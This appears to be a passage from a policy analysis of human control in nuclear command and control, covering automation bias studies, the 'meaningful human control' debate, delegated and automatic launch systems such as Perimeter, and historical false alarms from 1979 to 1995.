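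Independent information is information the officer can use to check the verdict. The US rule that two different kinds of sensor must detect an attack provides it, as long as the officer can see each sensor's data separately. If a program merges the data into one display with a single confidence score, the officer effectively has one source, which the program controls. A voice line to the radar site restores some independence, because the staff there can describe what their own equipment shows.

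A competent officer knows what a real attack would look like in the data and how the program tends to fail. Nobody has seen a large nuclear attack, so officers have to learn this from exercises. The program's verdict has to be wrong in some of those exercises, or officers will learn only that the program is reliable.

Authority to refuse means the officer can reject a verdict without a superior's permission, and the rejection has an effect. The usual example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a computer's report of a US attack as false in 1983. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. The errors would then come from the organization, and individual vigilance would not correct them.

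Officers may also be afraid to use their right to refuse. According to a passage that Amoroso and colleagues quote, an operator who overrides a system's recommendation "will be personally blamed if the override goes wrong", whereas an operator who follows a bad recommendation can blame the machine. The imbalance is probably worse in nuclear warning, where an officer who wrongly rejects an alarm may leave the country's leaders with no time to respond. A government could reduce it with a written rule that rejecting a system's verdict in good faith is not an offence. It could also record how often officers refuse. If they have confirmed every verdict in years of exercises, including the planted errors, their role is only a formality, even if the regulations give them the right to refuse.

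### The Red Cross approach to conventional weapons

States have discussed similar problems since 2014 in United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Su and colleagues trace one influential standard to the International Committee of the Red Cross, which in 2015 asked that humans keep significant control over a weapon's "critical functions". It named two, selecting targets and attacking them. A drone could fly and navigate by itself under this standard if a human controlled what it attacked.

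The Red Cross method of naming functions also applies to nuclear command, but its two functions cover only some of those a nuclear list would consider. Selecting targets corresponds to target selection and retargeting, and attacking them corresponds to launch authorization and execution. Neither covers warning assessment, attack characterization or force dispersal.

That gap matters because the two kinds of weapon can go wrong in different ways. An autonomous drone may find the wrong target after it has been sent out. A ballistic missile flies to a point that people chose earlier, often in peacetime, so a machine's error is more likely to do its damage before launch, by convincing leaders that an attack is under way. A state that copied the Red Cross list would therefore leave out early warning, which is already partly automated.

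According to Su and colleagues' summary of a 2024 UN report on the same talks, states think operators need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with international law. They also think operators should be able to exercise judgement, limit the weapon's tasks, targets, duration and area, change its mission, and interrupt or deactivate it. Most of this could apply to an officer who works with a warning program. The power to interrupt is much less useful in execution, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Supervision therefore protects less well against a mistaken nuclear launch than against a mistaken strike by a drone that is still circling.

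The United States already applies different standards to the two fields. Its directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while its nuclear policy calls for a human in the loop. According to Su and colleagues, the directive avoids "in the loop" because the phrase suggests continuous contact between a person and a weapon from launch to impact, which is seldom technically possible. This objection is weaker in nuclear command, where the important human acts come before the launch.

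Some governments resist the transfer for another reason. In closed meetings, officials from states without nuclear weapons said that stressing human control might legitimize human decisions to use such weapons. Su and colleagues attribute the removal of the nuclear clause from the US-led political declaration in 2023 to this concern. The Red Cross standard assumes that people may lawfully attack some targets, and these officials did not want to concede that people may lawfully use nuclear weapons. A declaration could partly meet their concern by stating that it implies no acceptance of nuclear use.

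### Evidence on automation bias

The case for trusting human authorization depends on how often people accept a machine's wrong answer. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft, with some of its features partly or wholly hidden, belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI program and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

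People with a moderate background in AI, measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience, were the most likely to switch after AI advice. They switched 25% of the time, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject. Participants who had identified every aircraft correctly in practice switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had identified none. These figures measure willingness to follow advice, which is a mistake only when the advice is wrong.

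Kahn and colleagues ran the same test in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves. Across all trials, including those with correct advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice only, a statistical model gives estimates of about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public.

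By the study's count, the cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of trials compared with 45.1%. This result is harder to interpret, because the study counted any failure to switch to a correct recommendation as a rejection, even if the person was confident in their first answer. The count may also include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet, because the 516 cadet trials are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice.

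Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets more careful. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested. But they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. In the statistical model, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is evidence against knowledge of AI being the main protection.

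Research on more senior officers is less direct. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. These officers are closer in rank to the people who handle nuclear warnings, but the survey measured their attitudes rather than their behaviour when a machine was wrong.

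Evidence from combat is more detailed but can't supply a rate. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to a base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had been following its self-defence rules of engagement and that the shootdown had no single cause. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment, which should have identified it to allied forces, had failed.

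FlightGlobal (2004) adds that the British inquiry criticized the Patriot's classification criteria, its firing doctrine and the crew's training. The battery was in "autonomous mode", which the magazine links to the battery's communications equipment. This probably means the crew was working without its usual links to other units, not that the battery fired by itself. If so, the operators had little independent information, very little time and rules that favoured firing. Automation bias may have played a part, but a careful crew could have made the same mistake under those conditions.

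A second Patriot accident that year brought the death toll to three. Horowitz and Kahn describe both accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The crews' established practice of defaulting towards the automated settings made this worse. Better individual judgement would help only if the army also changed that practice.

People can also wrongly overrule a machine. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A human-only rule would not have prevented this, because the error was in the human judgement that the rule protects.

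This evidence cannot show how officers would behave in a nuclear crisis. The participants in the experiments judged pictures of aircraft and faced no consequences. The advice they received was wrong about half the time, so they had reason to stay alert. A warning program might be right for years before it failed, and people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems, according to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite. The participants also answered before they saw the advice. An officer who sees the program's verdict first may anchor on it, so the experiments may understate the problem for anyone whose job is to confirm that verdict.

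An officer who believed that millions of lives depended on the answer might also distrust a correct alarm. Horowitz and Kahn mention research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose. The experiments covered only wrong advice that people accepted, and did not test whether they would notice an attack that the program had missed. Accident inquiries examine cases that ended badly and do not count the wrong classifications that crews caught in time. The evidence is good enough to reject the assumption that a person's approval makes a system safe, but not to estimate how often an officer would approve a false nuclear warning.

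### The dispute over "meaningful human control"

Diplomats often use "meaningful human control" to mean control that is more than formal. Russia says it objects to the phrase because international law does not clearly define it. Su and colleagues report that some observers suspect Russia of calling talks on AI governance premature to keep open the chance of a strategic advantage. Other states also dislike the vocabulary. The United States largely avoids the word "control" for conventional weapons, and the United Kingdom argues that the degree of human involvement should vary with the weapon and the circumstances.

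*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay for the US National Defense University, defines meaningful human involvement as the sustained ability to "understand, allow, challenge, and/or override system outputs". People may exercise this ability at the point of decision or "through upstream design authority". This definition is broad enough that an official who approved a warning program's rules years earlier could count as the human involved, even if no officer looked at the alarm. Annett and Giordano also want deeper human involvement where the risk is high, including mandatory checkpoints before a conflict escalates, but a government that adopted only their definition would not have promised any of that.

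Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, has proposed that the United States and China agree on a definition of "meaningful human control". The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (September 2026) reports that he wants to prevent the two countries from using the same language to justify different levels of machine autonomy. Without a shared definition, both could promise to keep warning assessment under meaningful human control, and both could sincerely claim to have kept that promise even if one required an officer to perform the assessment and the other required an officer only to supervise it.

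The proposal comes from a dialogue between US and Chinese experts that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. According to Brookings (2025), the participants found early on that the lack of shared definitions limited how precisely they could understand each other, so they compiled a glossary of AI terms. A glossary can ensure that a phrase has the same translation in both languages. To rule out the mismatch in the example, a definition would also have to specify what happens when the officer does nothing and whether the officer sees the evidence before the verdict.

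Two governments could write those details down without using the word "meaningful", to which Russia objects. They might agree that no warning goes to a national leader until a named officer has examined data from two separate sensors and confirmed the warning. This wording would still face Russia's wider objection to prescribing the form and degree of human involvement.

Washington and Beijing could now take this up through an official channel. Their presidents agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), published by CISS, the Tsinghua center that co-hosts the expert dialogue. As of September, neither government had publicly endorsed the experts' proposals, The Straits Times reported.

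## Launch authorization and the carrying out of the order

Almost every human-control declaration covers launch authorization, by name or by implication. It is harder to tell where authorization begins and ends, because a nuclear strike takes several human acts. A leader decides to use a weapon, officers authenticate and send the order, and a crew launches. A leader may also decide to stop the strike. A promise about "the decision" does not automatically cover the other acts.

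### The decision, the order and the crew

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 overview, a leader's decision to launch always passes down a human chain of command. No known command system lets a leader fire missiles by pressing a button. The chain of command has to deliver a properly authorized order and prevent a launch without one.

The Biden–Xi statement refers to "the decision to use nuclear weapons", but a nuclear war could involve dozens of such decisions, and the statement leaves open how many it covers. In ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former US official who suggested in 2021 that the White House rule out AI for nuclear decisions, insists that a human make the initial decision. Once nuclear weapons are flying, however, he expects AI to make many decisions, "potentially even including employment decisions". A government that shared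 this view could claim to have kept its pledge if a president ordered the first strike and software ordered the second. Drafters who want to prevent that should write "every decision to use nuclear weapons".

A promise about decisions to use nuclear weapons does not cover decisions to stop using them. US doctrine puts the carrying out of both under force direction. Termination probably belongs on a human-only list too, even though a machine that ends a war by mistake arguably does less harm than one that starts a war by mistake. An enemy who could trigger a false stop order could disarm a country in the middle of an attack, and leaders who feared this might fire everything at once. Ending a war also means judging whether the other side has really stopped. The list should make an exception for safety devices, such as a lock that blocks a weapon when the code is wrong, because they also stop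 launches and should work without an officer's approval.

A state that wants its declaration to cover sending and authenticating the order needs to include a word such as "executing". Shanahan treats the Biden–Xi statement as evidence of a consensus that AI must not replace human judgement in either authorization or execution, but the statement mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Soviet procedure included a step that even the word "executing" might not cover. Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet forces in peacetime were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leaders issued a "preliminary command", which enabled the communication channels to transmit one. The leaders did this over a conference call that probably included the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General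 Staff. Because the command did not launch anything, the threshold for issuing it was not prohibitively high. A state with a similar system could let software issue the preliminary command without breaking a promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons, even though the command removes the main physical barrier to a launch. A functional list would have to name this step, because the state could also claim that "executing" did not apply before there was a decision to execute.

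Congress's phrase "positive human actions" seems to apply to the launch crews at the end of the chain. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the US National Security Council, said on ChinaTalk that he thinks it also implies that a theater commander with delegated authority would have to act in person. Crews serve as a safeguard by checking that the order is genuine, not by reconsidering the president's decision. McGuire points out that they train to follow a valid order and that the government is confident they would. If software checked the codes and launched the missile, a forged message would only have to get past the software. With a crew in place, it would also have to deceive people, who may find it odd to receive a launch order when there is no apparent crisis.

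### Software that chooses the route of an order

In March 2025 Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the US bombers and land-based missiles, proposed using AI to find the "fastest and most secure pathway" for sending orders from the decision-maker to the unit that fires (Trevithick, 2025, *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*). He argued that a human operator could not tell which of many channels an enemy had compromised.

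A promise that humans will make the launch decision clearly allows software to choose how the order is routed, because the software does not affect whether the president orders a strike. It is less clear whether the French, British and US formula allows this, since it requires human control and involvement in actions "critical to" executing a decision, and delivering the order is surely critical. But if Neuman is right about the operators, requiring a person to approve each route would delay the order and add little judgement.

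A program that only chooses the route of an order cannot start a war, as long as the receiving crew authenticates the order independently. But it could delay or lose an order. The worst case might be that the launch order arrives but the cancellation, sent a minute later, is held up while the program looks for a safer channel. Neuman said that a human should make sure the transmitted data are "exactly right", which suggests a workable rule. Software may choose the route of an order but may not create, alter or withhold one, and a cancellation must be sent on every available channel at once.

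Jill Hruby's paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative lists better communications and automated retaliatory launch among the possible uses of AI in nuclear command, and notes that the implications vary dramatically. A declaration that banned AI from "execution" altogether would treat these two uses the same way.

### Uncrewed delivery vehicles after launch

A ballistic missile has no crew, and its guidance computer steers it without human input. Every such missile would violate a rule that required human control until the warhead exploded. The definition of "executing" therefore has to end at launch for a weapon that flies to a target people have already chosen.

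Newer weapons make a human-only rule harder to apply. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with intercontinental range, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could approach the United States from unexpected directions. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien 2019) describes both as ways to get past US missile defenses. Such a vehicle might travel for many hours. If it only avoids obstacles on its way to a fixed target, it does the same job as a missile's guidance system, but for longer. But if it can select its own target or decide whether to attack, a machine is making part of the decision to use a nuclear weapon.

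Vaddi describes a hypothetical case in which a president approves "option 1A", a plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region make the remaining decisions as they find and strike individual targets. He says that no US nuclear delivery system has such autonomy now, but he can imagine it in 30 years. McGuire would accept a clear rule against fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, partly because he thinks they might add little military value.

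A vehicle could also leave its base before anyone has decided to attack. A bomber can take off in a crisis, wait and return, because its crew needs a further order to attack. An uncrewed bomber or torpedo could do the same. If a state's pledge covered only "launch", a leader could send an uncrewed vehicle out on patrol and let its software decide whether to attack. Drafters can prevent this by defining launch authorization as the decision that commits a warhead to a target, regardless of when the vehicle departed.

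### Authority delegated in advance

Leaders have long worried that an attack might kill them before they could respond, and one answer is to let officers decide whether to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz report in *Out of the Loop* (2025) that US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Podvig reports that Soviet planners in the 1960s assumed a crisis would leave time to delegate launch authority if necessary.

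Delegation to an officer is compatible with a human-only rule, because a person still makes the binding judgement. But it may conflict with other commitments, such as the British one to "human political control", which is hard to reconcile with a launch on a colonel's own judgement. A human-only rule also does not stop a delegated officer from launching without good reason, so other safeguards are needed to prevent this. Soviet designers considered how many people should take part in a launch, and they aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid collision.

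The instructions an officer receives matter as much as the delegation of launch authority. An officer who may launch "if you judge that the government has been destroyed" has to decide whether it has been. An officer told to launch once a particular light has been on for an hour only carries out a rule that someone else wrote, and the equipment that controls the light determines whether the condition for launch is met.

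In Britain, the prime minister writes letters of last resort, which are sealed instructions to the commander of each missile submarine. The commander opens the letter only after concluding that the government no longer exists. The letter may leave the commander little choice about the response, but the commander must still judge whether the condition for opening it has been met. O'Brien suggests that the United States could do something similar.

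### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system, known as Perimeter or the Dead Hand, that comes much closer to automatic launch. Podvig describes it as a means of communication. It used special command missiles to transmit a launch order directly to individual silos, bypassing the intermediate levels of command. When the leaders issued the preliminary command, they also authorized at least one reserve command post to order a launch, but only after confirming that nuclear explosions had occurred and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were lost.

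Schwartz and Horowitz add that Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect explosions. If it detected one and found no working link to the leadership, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

Podvig says that nobody has established how much freedom the people in that bunker had to decide for themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations, citing David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, says that in the early 1980s Soviet leaders considered a version in which a computer alone would order retaliation. Podvig finds a similar idea in Soviet documents, in which the leaders would have activated an automatic mode during a "threatening period" and told the adversary about it. But the same documents show that the idea lacked support in the leadership and that the system never operated this way. Podvig concludes that somebody in the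 chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two US specialists in deterrence, describe a more automatic system. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), they quote Hoffman's description of Perimeter as "ultrafast and automated" once the leaders gave the order. In a later article, they say that a loss of contact leads to the launch of the command missiles, without mentioning a crew or any need to detect explosions. Podvig's version deserves more weight because it rests on Soviet documents and sets out the conditions in detail. According to Lowther and McGiffin, Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, has described Perimeter as improved and still functioning, but what its crew does today is not public.

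Perimeter would satisfy a launch-only pledge if its crew could refuse to send the order, because a human would then have made the final decision. If the crew had to send it once the conditions were met, they carried out the last step without exercising any real judgement. Even if they could refuse, sensors and a dead communications link determined when they became entitled to launch, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. A pledge that humans will decide on nuclear use would still allow a machine to determine which human decides. A state could close this gap by promising that launch authority will pass to another person only after an officer has confirmed that the leaders cannot act.

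### Standing orders that a machine triggers

Lowther and McGiffin want the United States to go further than Perimeter. Their War on the Rocks article *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, written about five years after their first, describes the procedure. Soon after an election, the president would go through a range of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. Staff would enter the choices into a system that could detect an attack and respond in one of two modes. In manual mode, it would display the response closest to the president's earlier choice and wait. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorize the response itself.

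It is debatable whether a launch in automatic mode is a human decision. Lowther and McGiffin think their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority because the president has chosen the responses and switched the system on. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) described their original proposal as giving AI "control over the launch button".

In automatic mode, the standing order fails the definition of a human-only function, because the president has set a policy about launching but the machine's output determines whether it applies. Carrying out the order requires judging whether an attack is happening, what kind it is and which scenario it resembles. Finding the "closest" response also takes judgement, since no real attack will match a rehearsed one exactly. The machine does all of this, and its output is binding. The delay between the president's choice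 and the launch does not settle whether the decision was human. A president who orders a launch for six o'clock has already made the decision, and carrying it out at six requires no further judgement about whether to launch.

Depending on how a pledge is worded, a government might still argue that the president controlled the decision by writing the rules. A more exact promise would be that no nuclear weapon will be launched unless an authorized person decides to launch it after the event that prompts the launch. Automatic mode would break this promise, but a submarine commander acting on a sealed letter would not, nor would a Perimeter crew that was free to refuse.

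### The argument for automatic retaliation

Lowther and McGiffin start from the view that deterrence works only if an adversary believes the United States will detect an attack and respond to it. Few of their critics would disagree. But the response has to be certain, not necessarily fast. In the 1970s, for example, Soviet strategy was to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Podvig cites a document suggesting that the Soviet military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, and counted on those to destroy 80 targets in the United States.

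They then claim that new weapons leave less time to decide. They quote a RAND engineer who says that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch, compared with half an hour for a long-range ballistic missile. Stealthy cruise missiles could destroy parts of the command system before anyone noticed them. O'Brien replies that hypersonic glide vehicles are slower than ordinary intercontinental missiles over a long flight, so they increase warning time. He accepts that cruise missiles fired from near the coast threaten Washington, but points out that Soviet submarines could have fired them too. This weakens the claim that the danger is new, but doesn't remove the danger.

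They next claim that a president may be unable to decide well in the time left. In the later article they add that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and would be learning on the job. This is a serious criticism of current practice, but rehearsing scenarios in peacetime would help whether or not a machine can launch. Manual mode offers the same preparation and leaves the decision with the president.

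Lowther and McGiffin also argue that the alternatives have serious drawbacks. The United States could build forces that survive a first strike, but it would have to accept many deaths before responding and change a modernization program already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. It could strike first on intelligence of a coming attack, which they call antithetical to American values. Or it could place missiles near its adversaries to put them under the same time pressure, hoping to force arms control talks. O'Brien thinks they overlook cheaper measures, such as mobile command posts, backup communications and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. He also notes that some missile submarines are always at sea. McGuire argues that the United States has already planned extensively for an attack that kills its leaders, and that removing the human would add "substantial risk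 for minimal benefit".

The proposal also needs software that can recognize an attack reliably. Lowther and McGiffin would have several differently designed algorithms assess the same data and would call in a human if they disagreed. But algorithms that share the same sensors can all be wrong when the data are false. O'Brien expects an adversary to feed false data to those sensors before a war and to destroy many of them once it begins. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that there are no data from nuclear wars to train on, and that making AI robust against deliberate manipulation has proved very difficult. An attack designed to confuse the sensors is also likely to make the algorithms disagree, which brings back the original problem of a person having to decide within a few minutes. In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin themselves expected AI to ease the time pressure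 only "to a small degree".

Finally, they suggest that a president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary, to encourage restraint. This is close to the idea that failed to persuade the Soviet leadership. Switching modes might deter a deliberate attack, but it would make any error in the warning system far more dangerous when tension was highest.

The argument for automatic launch is strongest for a surprise attack that kills the president before any decision. Even then, officers with delegated authority or submarine commanders with sealed orders could retaliate later. To justify automatic launch, Lowther and McGiffin would have to show that retaliation must begin within minutes and that surviving people could not order it. They show that the time to decide could be very short, but not that a later response would fail to deter. They also say their main concern is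 the shrinking time for decisions rather than whether the United States adopts this solution.

### What an automated threat might gain

A state that pledges never to automate launch may give up an advantage in bargaining. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out invites retaliation. A leader who hands the launch to a machine cannot back down as easily, which might make the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in *Delegating Destruction* (2026).

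Researchers asked 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024 and 117 members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024 to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Participants first read a vague warning from President Putin to NATO, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version of the explicit threat, Putin kept control of the launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically. Each member of the public saw one version, while the MPs saw both in random order.

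In the 2023 survey, Schwartz and Horowitz stated outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from the two later surveys to make the test harder. The table compares responses to the automated threat with responses to the explicit threat under Putin's control.

| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | Support for crossing the line | Perceived chance of accidental use |
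|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed, compared with 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| Public, 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
| MPs, 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% and 38.5%) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference (28.2% and 26.3%) |

The result for MPs matters most because they are closest to the people who would decide. It fits the theory only in part, since MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat but did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

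The effect on MPs was also small. Automation moved their support by 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale (p ≈ 0.04, close to the usual threshold for significance). Making the threat explicit, with Putin still in control, had already moved it by 0.39 points. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) calls the changes "meaningful but modest".

A real government would probably gain less than the surveys suggest. Participants read that British and US intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and, in the 2023 version, that the automated system was on. Outside an experiment, a state would have to prove this without revealing its software, and its rivals would suspect a bluff. The participants also faced no risk, and all were British.

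The scenario involved an invader trying to keep NATO out of a war, whereas Lowther and McGiffin want to deter a nuclear attack on the United States. The surveys therefore provide no direct evidence that automation would strengthen that kind of deterrence. They suggest that a state with no plans for nuclear blackmail would lose little by pledging not to use automatic launch. Schwartz and Horowitz favour a binding international ban, although they concede that compliance might be impossible to verify.

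## Warning assessment and attack characterization

A leader who keeps full control over launching still relies on a report of whether an attack is under way, who is attacking and on what scale. If software produces that report, a human still decides whether to launch, but the software's output determines most of what that person believes about the situation. The report depends on two separate judgements, warning assessment and attack characterization, which both come after detection, a task machines already do.

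### Detection, assessment and characterization

Detection means registering a physical event, such as a burst of heat or an object crossing a radar beam. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how satellites compared the heat they registered with the heat patterns of earlier Soviet launches. Other events in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar, so the system has to be sensitive enough to catch every launch but not so sensitive that it overwhelms officers with irrelevant signals. People set that sensitivity but do not watch the raw signal, and a human-only declaration could not sensibly require them to.

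Warning assessment starts once a sensor has registered something. On 3 October 1979 a US radar reported a missile launched from a submarine off the coast of Oregon. The radar had detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Officers had to judge whether an attack was happening. Colonel William Odom, a White House military assistant who took the Pentagon's call, said it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), a summary of declassified records.

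In March 1980, sensors correctly detected submarine-launched missiles that Soviet forces had fired from the Kuril Islands during training. Officers still had to determine where one of the missiles was going, which is part of attack characterization. The area where it might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to a White House record published by the National Security Archive. The officers ended their conference call after five minutes, when it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

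If a declaration reserved only warning assessment for humans, an officer would have to judge whether the object in October was an attack. In a case like the one in March, an officer would have to confirm that a missile was in the air, but software alone could determine that it was heading for Oregon.

### How US officers assess an alarm

The US requirement for two physically different kinds of sensor was long established by 1980. Hart and Goldwater describe four main command posts that received warning data: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) post in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) post, whose command ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's; and a reserve post in Maryland. The satellites and the newest submarine-warning radars sent data directly to all four. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis, so their officers had two separate calculations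 of any submarine missile attack. Most other sensors, including the radars that watched for long-range missiles from Soviet territory, reported only to NORAD.

When the data were threatening or ambiguous, the four posts held a conference call. There were three levels of conference.

| Conference | Who took part | Purpose | Times held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | To judge whether the data showed a threat to North America | 3,703 routine and 147 for possible threats, January 1979 to June 1980 |
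| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | To determine the nature of the threat and start protecting forces | 4 in 1979 and 1980 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | To respond to a threat that persisted | Never, as of October 1980 |

NORAD's part in these calls was to report how much confidence it had in the warning. On 6 June 1980, for example, it reported "no confidence" in displays that showed about 2,000 missiles, according to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. A confidence report lets an officer reject a display without first finding the fault, which took engineers much longer to trace in this case.

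### The false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995

On 9 November 1979 a test scenario entered the live warning system, and the displays at NORAD showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. In his report on the incident, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Brown concedes that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. The same picture appeared at SAC and the Pentagon, so it did not look like a local fault, as Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. But all three displays drew on the same false data, so their agreement was not evidence of an attack.

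The officers could also look at data directly from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no launches. Staff at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the mismatch within a minute, and Brown says the conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes. Brown took the incident as proof of a design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". That is fair, but the officers could override the computer only because they had information that it had not corrupted.

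The alarm of 3 June 1980 was much less convincing. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and soon afterwards 200. When SAC called NORAD, its staff had no sign of a launch. The Pentagon's display stayed clear for 12 minutes, then showed 200 missiles, and later 220 long-range missiles that had supposedly all landed already. A faulty circuit in the equipment that formatted NORAD's outgoing messages was randomly replacing zeros with twos. The false numbers never appeared on NORAD's warning screen, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other posts.

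Hart and Goldwater report that every command post recognized the data as false within minutes. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. Software could make some of these checks, and NORAD later added a program that compared outgoing messages with the data behind them. But a simpler program had been installed right after the June 3 alarm to catch a repeat, and it failed to catch the one on June 6.

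There is some disagreement about how dangerous these alarms were. Hart and Goldwater insist that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war. Congress's auditors at the GAO testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two statements are compatible, because SAC had bomber crews start their engines on both days but nobody moved towards a launch order. The senators also asked whether officers busy tracing stray data would have recognized a real attack that followed, a problem that human judgement does not solve. Brown similarly worried that repeated false alarms might cause a real one "to be ignored".

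Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the system falsely reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The usual explanation is that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the political tension at the time, when the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe.

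Petrov had expectations about US strategy that the computer lacked. According to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*, he reasoned that the United States would open a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also doubted the satellite technology, and he judged the alarm false. Ground radars, which would have detected real missiles minutes later, showed nothing. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) quotes him describing "a funny feeling in my gut".

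Petrov's reasoning was sensible but could have been wrong. A small strike intended to kill the Soviet leadership might have begun with a few missiles, and another officer with the same training might have reported an attack. Petrov also did not control whether the alert left the bunker, because it had already gone automatically to general staff headquarters. Other people would have weighed his report, and Soviet forces could not launch until the leaders had issued a preliminary command. The popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war therefore goes beyond the evidence. Chatham House, a British research institute, includes the incident among its case studies and finds that they commonly relied on humans as gatekeepers.

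On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a large rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. Scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, but its flight resembled that of a US submarine-launched missile. According to the standard account, the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who used his nuclear briefcase to open a conference. Specialists disagree about how seriously the Russian command took the warning. Within minutes, the radar track showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

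Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. People were involved at every stage of the Russian assessment, but they lacked the information that would have explained the alarm. A human-only rule would not have given them that information, though a program that automatically compared radar tracks with announced launches might have done so.

### What an alarm is worth

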